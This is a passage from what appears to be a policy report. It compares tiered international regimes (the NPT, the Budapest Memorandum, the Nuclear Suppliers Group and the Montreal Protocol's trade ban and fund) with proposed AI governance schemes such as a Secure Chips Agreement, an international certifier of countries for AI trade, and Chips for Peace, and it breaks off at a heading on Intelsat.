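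The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no state could rush to test a bomb to qualify. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block a change that would admit another state to the upper tier.

The five nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state acquire them. The other parties may not make or acquire such weapons, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty does not require the five to accept inspections, so its core members accept less inspection than the others, the opposite of what one would expect in most tiered regimes.

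### What the lower class receives

Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with particular regard to developing countries. Article V offers access to peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excludes the cost of research. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use these explosions to dig canals and harbours, but no state ever received one. Founders of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by promising access to a particular kind of system that is obsolete by the time they deliver it.

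In Article VI, all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament, but the article sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors. The treaty did set deadlines for inspection agreements with the non-nuclear-weapon states. Original members in this group had to start negotiating an agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring it into force within eighteen months of starting.

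A party may withdraw under Article X on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The same article originally gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, because after twenty-five years a majority of the parties had to decide how long the treaty would continue. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

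### Promises of protection

The treaty contains no security assurance. In Resolution 255 of June 1968, the UN Security Council recognised that it would have to act immediately if a non-nuclear state were attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. It also welcomed the stated intention of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to help a victim that belonged to the treaty. This was a positive assurance, but any permanent member could veto the action it envisaged, so a state threatened by one of the three could expect little from it. India and Pakistan were among the five Council members that abstained.

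Negative assurances came later, as separate national declarations. In April 1995, a month before the decision to extend the treaty, the Council adopted Resolution 984, which took note of statements by all five nuclear-weapon states. China promised unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. The other four made an exception for a non-nuclear state that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed one.

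The timing illustrates the commitment problem. The five nuclear-weapon states gave these security assurances when they needed the other parties' votes to extend the treaty, and they needed those votes much less after the extension in May 1995. Non-nuclear states still want the assurances in a binding treaty.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union collapsed. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily have used the weapons, though it might have gained control of them in time. Soldatenko (2023), in *Constructive Ambiguity of the Budapest Memorandum at 28*, recounts that Ukraine asked for compensation and for legally binding guarantees from the United States and Russia. Ukraine had reason to worry, because Russia's parliament claimed the Ukrainian port of Sevastopol in 1993, during the talks. But Washington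 would not offer Ukraine the kind of guarantee it gave its allies, and Moscow did not want it to.

The compromise was the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), which Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed in Budapest. The three nuclear powers committed themselves to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
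- refrain from the threat or use of force against it;
- refrain from economic coercion;
- seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine became the victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against it, with the usual exception for attacks made together with a nuclear-armed state.

All four signatories also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments. Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar memoranda, and France and China gave their own assurances, according to the strategy journal War on the Rocks.

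Most of these commitments repeated older promises. Soldatenko identifies two additions, the duty to consult and the unqualified reference to existing borders. Russia had earlier recognised those borders only within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a post-Soviet grouping that it dominated. Ukraine also received nuclear fuel rods and relief from its oil and gas debts, according to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024). Russia could not cancel those benefits once it had delivered them.

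Ukrainian officials knew they were getting less than they had hoped for. According to the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the US ambassador responded to a 1992 draft by telling Ukraine's foreign ministry that Washington would not give binding guarantees. American negotiators kept to the word "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested the commitment the United States had made to NATO allies.

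The Ukrainian and Russian texts nevertheless use the word for "guarantees", and all the language versions are equally valid. The Ukrainian version also "enters into force" on signature, a phrase typical of treaties, whereas the English one becomes "applicable". Soldatenko argues that the signatories deliberately made the text ambiguous. Ukraine's parliament had made its accession to the NPT conditional on guarantees in an international legal document, and the ambiguity allowed it to say the condition had been met. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN in 2014, but the UN Secretariat holds that registration can't turn a political document into a treaty.

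Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, argued that the memorandum obliged Russia only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Cohen, writing in the *Kyiv Post*, pointed out that the memorandum's first two clauses contain other obligations. The memorandum's legal status matters little here, because the UN Charter already prohibited the invasion.

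Even if the Budapest Memorandum is fully binding, it does not commit Britain and the United States to send Ukraine troops or weapons. It requires them to seek help for Ukraine only if there is aggression involving nuclear weapons, and they would have to seek it from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Two of the negotiators recalled an oral American promise to respond to Russian violations. One of them, Steven Pifer, thinks the response should include military assistance, but nobody seems to have settled the details at the time.

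A former Ukrainian diplomat credited the duty to consult with helping to resolve a dispute with Russia over Tuzla Island in 2003. But in March 2014 Russia stayed away when the other three signatories met in Paris.

Budjeryn and Umland (2021) argue in *Damage Control* that Russia's breach of the Budapest Memorandum undermined the rationale of the whole non-proliferation regime, because the memorandum had explicitly linked Ukraine's security to the NPT. Ukraine could probably justify leaving the treaty, because its parliament declared on joining that it would treat any use of force by a nuclear power as the kind of extraordinary event that Article X requires for withdrawal. It has stayed in and asked for stronger guarantees instead. Soldatenko thinks the memorandum helped Ukraine make its case for Western weapons, so even the broken promise had some use, though it was a poor substitute for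 a deterrent.

### States that stayed out or left

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it. India called the treaty discriminatory. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and after China's first nuclear test, India sought a security guarantee from the great powers but didn't get one. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and withdrew on 10 January 2003, according to the Nuclear Museum. It first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

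These cases fit the argument in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees have decided that the bomb was essential to their security. In this theory, a state needs both an opportunity to get the bomb and a reason to want it, namely a grave threat that no reliable ally would protect it from. Exclusion from a treaty would therefore not be enough by itself to make a state seek the bomb.

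Suppliers organised against such states after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree by consensus on rules for nuclear exports. Under Article III of the NPT, an exporter need only ensure that the IAEA inspects what it sells and the material produced with it. In 1992 the group began to require inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities. This rule shut out India, Pakistan and Israel, because no state with a weapons programme could accept such inspections. Formally, the rule penalised conduct, since a state could accept the inspections without joining the treaty.

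In September 2008, at US urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that buyers accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Pakistan wanted a similar arrangement and did not get one, though China kept building reactors there, saying an older agreement covered them.

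India gained access to nuclear trade after thirty-four years because Washington wanted it as a partner and suppliers wanted its market. Pakistan, in the same legal position, got nothing. The lesson for other non-members would be to make themselves valuable to a leading member, though they might conclude that they only need to wait long enough. Non-nuclear parties to the NPT had their own reason for resentment, since India now enjoyed much of the trade that they had given up weapons to obtain.

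If an AI agreement granted exemptions in this way, an outsider might do better by building a large AI industry than by holding back. Members would avoid this if they published conditions for every applicant and did not waive them for friends. India's failed bid to join the suppliers' group in 2016 depended on the same kind of discretion.

### Do guarantees stop states from seeking the bomb?

Ukraine had assurances, whereas the United States has committed to defend its allies. Most of the quantitative research concerns such defense commitments. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. In their introduction to the same journal issue,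 Gartzke and Kroenig noted that this finding agrees with the conventional wisdom among policymakers. The three earlier studies that Knopf reviewed found an effect in the same direction, though a modest one.

South Korea's history shows why the effect of a security guarantee is hard to isolate. The United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country in 1971, and Seoul began a secret nuclear weapons programme. Seoul gave the programme up in the mid-1970s under American pressure, which included threats to the alliance. Doubts about the guarantee seem to have encouraged the programme, but the guarantee also gave Washington leverage because it could threaten to withdraw it. A promise to a rival would not provide that leverage, because a rival has no alliance to lose.

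Selection is a further problem because great powers do not give guarantees at random. Suppose 40 of 100 states face a serious threat, and guarantees cover 30 of these and 10 of the 60 safe states. Safe states never seek the bomb. Threatened states seek it 40 percent of the time without a guarantee and 20 percent of the time with one. Then 6 of the 40 guaranteed states seek the bomb (15 percent), compared with 4 of the 60 states without a guarantee (7 percent). In a simple comparison, guarantees would appear to more than double the risk that a state seeks the bomb, even though in this invented example they halve that risk for threatened states.

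Researchers can adjust for the level of threat only if they can measure it, and governments may know of dangers to themselves that no dataset records. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, if patrons prefer to protect states that had little interest in the bomb anyway. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, adds that cause and effect run in both directions, since a nuclear programme can strengthen a great power's commitment. Some states may have guarantees because they threatened to build weapons.

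Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, studied a different outcome, armed conflict, and found that an alliance with a nuclear power did more to prevent it than nuclear weapons stationed on the ally's soil. This suggests that the commitment matters more than the stationed weapons. But all of these studies are about protecting allies, and they provide little evidence on whether a rival would hold back in return for a promise not to attack it.

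### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT review it about every five years. The latest conference lasted four weeks in New York and ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome document. It was the third in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, produced four drafts but did not put the last one forward for adoption. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes him calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

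The main cause was Iran, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The parties could not agree on a paragraph that described Iran's breaches of its obligations and stated that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a separate decision on improving the review process. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Iran's delegate replied that the United States and Israel had begun their second war against his country in less than eight months.

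Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, was attacked by the United States, a nuclear-weapon state, and Israel, which never joined. The attacks did not break the assurances in UN Security Council Resolution 984, which cover only nuclear weapons. The United States would argue that Iran had forfeited any protection by stockpiling uranium enriched beyond civilian needs. Other non-nuclear states can still see that their assurances leave them open to conventional attack. A promise to AI outsiders that covered only one kind of attack, such as cyberattacks, would likewise leave them open to other kinds.

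The disarmament text also grew weaker during the negotiations. According to the United Nations account, by the fourth draft the drafters had removed or softened passages on no first use, legally binding negative assurances, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) complained of "intransigence from the five nuclear-armed states".

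The treaty has been in force for fifty-six years, and North Korea is the only party to have announced its withdrawal. The next review is due in 2031. An unequal agreement can evidently survive a long delay in keeping its main promise to the states without nuclear weapons. However, many of those states never wanted such weapons, and others had an ally's protection. Developers that expect to earn large profits from AI may be less patient with such a delay.

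### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts this model to computing hardware. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check how well countries enforced them, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on Article III of the NPT, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not met the agency's standards.

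The agreement would develop in four phases. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then make each holder responsible for chips that went missing, and audit a random sample. Next they would require chips to have security features, which might confirm a chip's location or stop it from working without regular approval. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last phase.

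Belfield gives two reasons why this might work better than controls on nuclear supplies. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

He accepts that critics may call the agreement hierarchical, as they do the NPT, and that it could increase tension with China. He defends it by saying that the US export controls of 2024 offered China no way to regain access to advanced chips, whereas his agreement would. But he also thinks the agency is more likely to consist of US allies, without China. If China cannot join and members withhold chips from every country outside the agency, China could not regain access under his agreement either. The agency would have to inspect and certify non-members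 for their access to chips to depend on their conduct.

Belfield's other proposal is a joint project by the United States, its allies and leading companies to train frontier AI. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which each partner country's tier of access depends on its contribution. The United States would probably make the final decisions and host the data centres. Allies could object or withdraw, and their control of parts of the chip supply chain would give them some bargaining power. They might remember that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

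| | NPT | Secure Chips Agreement | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on admission | Any state may join, but the 1967 date fixes its class | Participating states, guided by the agency | The United States and its partners |
| What those outside the top tier receive | Peaceful technology and a pledge to disarm | Chips, if they meet the standards | Access to models for allies, information for rivals |
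| What brings a penalty | Refusing inspection or seeking weapons | Failing the standards or staying outside the agency | Being a rival, whatever its conduct |

Belfield would keep adversaries out of the project because of the risk of espionage. He recognises that this could be dangerous. A rival that expects to lose the race can submit, negotiate or try to coerce the project, possibly with cyberattacks or military strikes. To make negotiation more attractive, he suggests several forms of reassurance:

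- The American government would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret, because it would have to persuade allies and companies to take part.
- The project could give rivals some of the information its partners already exchange, such as when a training run will start and how much compute it will use. It could add edited versions of its safety assessments.
- Investment would rise step by step. The larger the shared project became, the harder it would be for a partner to hide another of similar size.
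- Rivals could eventually monitor the project, and perhaps inspect it, under arrangements like those of the US–Russian arms treaties.

These four measures would help a rival that mainly feared a secret programme more than one that feared the public programme, because none of them limits what the project may build. Belfield presents a clear lead over China as one of the project's main benefits, and China would learn from the notice of each training run how fast that lead was growing. The argument about surprise attack is also weaker than it looks, because with the data centres on American soil and American agencies in charge of their security, Washington might be able to launch a cyberattack without asking anyone.

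### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The NPT's drafters could use a cut-off date because a nuclear explosion is a single event that other countries can detect, and AI has no equivalent. By Belfield's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10^25. A threshold set at the frontier in 2019 would have been ten thousand times below the frontier three years later. If founders admitted everyone who passed a fixed threshold, the upper tier would keep growing. If they kept raising it, outsiders that were about to qualify would accuse the founders of deliberately shutting them out. Announcing a future cut-off date would start the rush to qualify that the NPT avoided.

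Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed regulate activities, so they don't need a privileged class of states. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This proposal avoids the NPT's arbitrary cutoff date, but its founders would still have to decide who runs the laboratory and who may use its models.

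With AI, the upper tier's advantage may also keep growing. Once a nuclear power can survive an attack and destroy the attacker's cities, more warheads add little to its security. AI systems, however, may help build their successors, which would widen a lead. Non-nuclear states could tolerate waiting decades for disarmament partly because the weapons they had given up did not become steadily more useful to the states that kept them. States that gave up frontier AI might become more dependent and less able to object with each year they waited.

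A right to withdraw would then lose its value. North Korea tested a bomb less than four years after leaving the NPT. Belfield thought training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030. A state that had stopped at GPT-4's level and left the agreement that year, on three months' notice, would need ten thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4 to catch up, and its former partners might control the supply of chips. Theft or better algorithms could narrow the gap, but the state could not count on either.

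Lower-tier members could protect themselves better by refusing the kind of indefinite extension that the NPT's parties accepted in 1995. An AI agreement could lapse every year or two unless they voted to renew it, which would give the upper tier a regular reason to keep its promises. The interval would have to be short, because the threat to let the agreement lapse is useful only while the lower tier could still catch up.

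## The Montreal Protocol and proposals to certify countries for AI trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also divides its parties into two tiers with different duties. But the lower tier received money and later deadlines, and the treaty bans trade in the chemicals with states outside it. Every state has joined. Two proposals from 2023 and 2024 would similarly use trade to draw countries into AI safety standards, though they took most of their models from aviation, finance and nuclear energy.

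### The trade ban and its exception

The treaty's main targets were CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, and to clean circuit boards. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, the current text of the trade rules, the parties have several duties towards non-parties:

- They had to stop importing the original group of chemicals from non-parties on 1 January 1990, and stop exporting to them on 1 January 1993.
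- They had to list products that contain these chemicals and ban imports of them from non-parties.
- They had to decide by 1994 whether they could also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.
- They must discourage exports of technology for making or using most of the chemicals, and give no new subsidies, credits or insurance for such exports. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or replacing them is exempt.

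The article's original wording, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes, banned developing-country parties from exporting the chemicals to non-parties starting in 1993. These parties had extra years to make CFCs, so without the rule a developing country could have joined, kept its factories running and supplied all the non-parties.

Under an exception in Article 4(8), members may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has submitted data to show it. Article 4(9) treats a party as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. According to an official memo from the Global Atmosphere Division, non-parties that reported full compliance and supplied their data by 31 March 1993 would escape the trade controls. Parties that failed to ratify the treaty's 1990 amendment or submit data by 12 May 1993 would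 count as non-parties for the chemicals the amendment added.

The exception makes what looks like a penalty for non-membership close to a penalty for conduct. In the earlier worked example, an outsider facing a penalty for conduct needed far less trust in the members. The exception still doesn't guarantee trade, because the members judge whether the outsider complies, and the text says only that they "may" then permit it. The outsider must also comply with Article 4 itself, which means cutting off other non-parties, so a state could not qualify by phasing out its own CFCs if it went on selling to a neighbour that had not.

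### Later deadlines and the Multilateral Fund

Under Article 5 of the consolidated treaty, *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987), a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person a year could delay its compliance by ten years. This was not enough for China and India, whose delegations drafted an agreement in 1990 under which developing countries would phase out the chemicals if they received a grace period of about ten years, money for the agreed extra costs and access to the replacement technology.

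The parties met in London that June and created the Multilateral Fund to pay those costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and could receive up to $80 million more as further countries joined. Developing countries hold seven of the fourteen seats on the committee that runs it. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of both the developing and the developed countries, so the donors cannot change the terms alone.

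The amended Article 5 also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology that developed countries provide. A developing country that does not get this support can notify the Secretariat that it is unable to meet its obligations, and the parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered its case. The NPT gave its non-nuclear parties no comparable protection if the five nuclear powers failed to disarm.

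### Why every state joined

China joined the Montreal Protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. By 2009 the treaty had 196 parties. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/1* (2009) described this as universal ratification and as more parties than any other treaty had.

Barrett's models of self-enforcing treaties gave little hope for agreements among many countries, but he later gave the trade ban much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol's success. In his account, a country outside a small group of members loses little trade, but as the group grows, staying out costs more and joining costs less. Past some tipping point, every remaining country is better off joining, so members hardly ever have to carry out their threat to restrict trade.

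Suppose a treaty bans trade between members and non-members. There are 100 equal countries, and trade between any two is worth 0.25 a year to each. Before counting lost trade, joining costs a country 10 a year more than it gains from its own restraint. If k others have already joined, a country loses 0.25k a year by staying out and 10 + 0.25(99 − k) by joining. It therefore joins once k reaches 70. Below that number every country has reason to stay out, so such a treaty benefits from a clause that delays its start until enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled.

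The same example can be applied to the two rival explanations, the fund and cheap substitutes, because both reduce the cost of joining. If a fund pays 8 of the 10 that joining costs, the tipping point falls from 70 countries to 54. If better substitutes make joining free, it falls to 50. If joining costs 25 or more, the trade ban cannot induce the last country to join even when all the others are members.

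The history fits a combination of the trade ban and the fund better than the ban alone. China and India knew about Article 4 from 1987 and stayed out, then joined within two years of the agreement on the fund. But by then the import ban was in force and the export ban was approaching, so it is hard to isolate the fund's effect too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had also announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, so any country that stayed out to protect its CFC industry would have been defending a shrinking business.

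All three changes came within a few years of each other, and every state is now a member, so researchers have no lasting group of outsiders to compare. The closest test is a review of treaties in general by Hoffman and colleagues (2022). *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the review found treaties with a trade component much more likely to produce their intended economic and social effects. This is weak evidence that the ozone ban in particular worked, since governments may attach trade measures mostly to treaties they already intend to keep.

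### Climate clubs

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, generalised the trade penalty. Members of his proposed club agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge a flat percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, so customs officers need not calculate the emissions from making each product. Using economic theory and a computer model of the world's regions, Nordhaus found that without sanctions on non-participants, only coalitions that barely reduced emissions were stable. Small trade penalties could keep a large coalition with high levels of abatement stable.

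The participation figures depend on the carbon price the club requires. In early results that Nordhaus presented at a lecture, reported by the research institute IIASA (2014), a majority of regions would join at $25 or $50 a ton, but fewer would at $75 to $100. Peterson's *Climate Club*, a proposal based on the published model, states that a 4 percent tariff is enough for high participation at prices up to $50.

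This is a penalty for non-membership in its pure form, but any country can end it by accepting the carbon price and joining.

The results also suggest that trade penalties would have to be much larger for AI. A tariff of a few percent can outweigh a moderate carbon price, but a state that expects frontier AI to transform its economy or armed forces would give up far more by stopping development. This is one reason AI proposals rely on withholding chips as well as closing markets.

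### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues made the first detailed proposal of this kind for AI. They would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries, not companies. It would work in four steps:

1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators, companies and outside experts. As one possibility, countries would have to license models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
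2. It assesses whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them.
4. As an option, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified.

The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 members, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight is inadequate. Another model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about forty members that sets rules against money laundering. It lists countries with weak controls, including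 countries outside the group.

Trager and colleagues cite the records of civil aviation and the FATF as a sign that their proposal is feasible. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, and the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Both figures are weak evidence about the effect of certification itself, because aircraft improved enormously over those decades and, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

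The fourth step resembles the ozone treaty's requirement that a compliant outsider also cut off other non-parties. Enforcing a treaty normally takes political effort that each member would rather leave to the others. But if domestic law already requires the trade restrictions, a government has to make an effort to stop enforcing them. The arrangement could still collapse if one of a few key markets left. It would also do little to accommodate a country that wanted to meet every safety standard and keep trading with an uncertified ally.

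As well as giving outsiders access to markets, the organisation could monitor companies for countries that cannot afford their own regulator, help those countries meet the standards, and arrange for safe AI technologies to be shared. Other states would need board seats too, but some seats might go to the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time, so a country could join the top group later. The NPT does not allow this, because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1967.

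National regulators would inspect their own companies, so that international inspectors would not carry secrets from one country to another. A leading state might also recommend a standard without explaining it, to avoid revealing secrets. Countries further behind would then have to obey rules whose justification they could not check, and they might suspect that some rules were meant to protect the leaders' market.

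The proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Certification could reassure an outsider that a rival's companies were following safety rules, but it would not cover the rival's cyber command.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a smaller founding group with more control over the chip supply. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because companies in those countries contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from developing or possessing high-risk systems. They could withhold chips, cloud computing and model weights from non-members. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and would then lose access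 to chips.

"Most states" willing to accept the package could join, but O'Keefe left open whether non-democracies could. If China were excluded, it could not end the chip ban by regulating its developers, which is also a weakness of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

| | Who may join | What outsiders can gain | What brings a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Any state | Money and later deadlines on joining; trade if they comply from outside | Staying out without proven compliance |
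| Climate club | Any country that accepts the carbon price | Tariff-free trade on joining | Staying out |
| IAIO | Any country that passes the assessment | Certification, help with regulation | Lack of certification |
| Chips for Peace | Most states; democracy requirement undecided | Shared benefits on joining | Staying out, or expulsion for breaking the rules |

O'Keefe would let the countries receiving benefits lead in deciding what those benefits should be. Options include subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, training and cash. But a country that received chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. The benefits therefore have to be useful to the recipient but of little use to it if it defects, and O'Keefe thinks the scheme may depend on finding benefits that meet both conditions.

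### Benefits as a reason to join

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and profits. Frontier states could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. A state that expected a reliable share might also think it had less to lose by dropping out of the AI race.

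As the earlier example of benefits delivered in instalments showed, some kinds of benefit strengthen a competitor. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which shared technology draws in a follower that would otherwise have stayed out of the race. The ozone fund did not have this problem, because it paid for factories to switch to safer chemicals, which directly reduced the danger. But poorer states have good reason to doubt a promise of large transfers of money from AI profits, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

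Access to models is easier to withdraw, which suits the provider but leaves the recipient dependent on foreign systems, as outsiders already fear. Dennis and colleagues recommend mechanisms to hold providers to their commitments. The Montreal Protocol has two that might carry over: equal votes on how the fund spends its money, and a defence for countries that cannot comply because the promised help never came.

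They also consider a case in which the United States gains an extremely dominant position in AI. It might then share restricted benefits with rival states, less to recruit them than to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They expect this to be politically harder than sharing with friendly countries.

### What has come of these proposals

No international organisation certifies countries for AI trade, and the ideas have survived mainly as parts of other plans. Scholefield and colleagues discussed both conditional trade and benefit sharing in their 2025 review, and argued that other states would have a powerful incentive to sign such an agreement if the United States and China adopted it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a milder penalty. An international mechanism would continuously assess countries' participation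 and tie the results to their reputation, partly to discourage them from withdrawing at will. Members lose nothing by giving a country a bad rating, but a state that believes its security is at stake would probably accept one.

### Can anyone see who complies?

Inspectors for the ozone treaty can check the tonnes of chemicals produced, imported and exported, and atmospheric measurements provide a second check. In 2018 scientists reported that levels of one banned CFC were falling more slowly than expected, and others later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Air sampling can't detect an AI training run. A certifier could count chips and inspect data centres, but it would also have to judge whether a national regulator was competent and honest, as the FATF does with financial regulators. O'Keefe says nobody yet knows whether states can monitor and enforce AI rules at an acceptable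 cost.

Certifiers would also lack an agreed standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty jurisdictions cover the same four functions in similar terms, but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea use both a property of the model itself and a numerical threshold. A certifier could confirm that a country has AI rules much more easily than it could show that two countries' rules are equally strict.

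Standards would also have to change quickly. The ozone treaty added chemicals through amendments that each state had to ratify separately. By October 2009, 193 parties had ratified the 1990 amendment, but only 160 had ratified the 1999 amendment. An AI agreement that relied on ratification would be out of date long before the last member approved a change. Trager and colleagues propose letting the standards body revise its rules regularly, which is faster, but countries would have to accept rules they have not yet seen.

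The import ban would be harder to police than the export ban. A refrigerator containing CFCs is easy to identify, but a circuit board cleaned with them looks like any other. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning such goods in Decision V/17 but never did. Customs officers would have the same trouble identifying a car designed with help from an uncertified AI system. They could more realistically block the AI service itself, though users could still reach it through the internet.

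### Would a dominant supplier accept a neutral certifier?

The United States has reasons to keep deciding for itself which countries get chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, recommended that the US government sort countries into tiers for chip exports and use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". A neutral certificate that entitled its holder to chips would remove that leverage. CNAS (2025), also an American think tank, favoured data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided that safeguards kept them from overtaking the United States in computing power. An impartial certifier would have no grounds to refuse a country because it was catching up with the United States.

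Trager and colleagues seem to have expected this. They describe certification as probably necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, since governments already base export decisions on other considerations. They also note that the FAA runs its own checks in addition to the international audits. But if certification is not sufficient, suppliers could still refuse an outsider that met every safety standard.

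Trade law offers limited help to a country refused certification. Trager and colleagues argue that AI trade restrictions could comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules if they protected safety without arbitrary discrimination and no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. A country refused for political reasons might have a case, but the country restricting trade could invoke national security, and the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

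A supplier might accept a certifier for some goods and not others. The supplier could guarantee certified countries access to models and a modest quantity of chips, while keeping discretion over the largest clusters. This would give outsiders some access they could count on and leave the supplier most of its leverage.

### What if the outsider builds its own supply?

A chip ban would probably have more force at first than the CFC ban did. The chemistry for making CFCs was old, and India and China both had factories. But according to O'Keefe, one Taiwanese company makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

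But a ban also gives the excluded country a reason to build its own supply. O'Keefe acknowledges that China is trying to do so, and that if it succeeds, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". Other countries could then buy from China instead of meeting the standards. In the invented example above, an outsider would then lose less trade for each new member, so the tipping point would move further away or disappear.

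China and India had similar leverage in 1990. Their future refrigerator industries could have undone much of the other countries' effort, so the existing parties offered them money. AI exporters would have the most to offer an outsider with this leverage while it still depended on their chips. Once it no longer did, they would probably have to pay more for its restraint.

Safe substitutes made the Montreal Protocol easier to agree to, since a country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators. A state that gives up training frontier models can rent other countries' models for much of its economy, but renting does not replace having its own military systems.

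## Intelsat and the AGI project modelled on it

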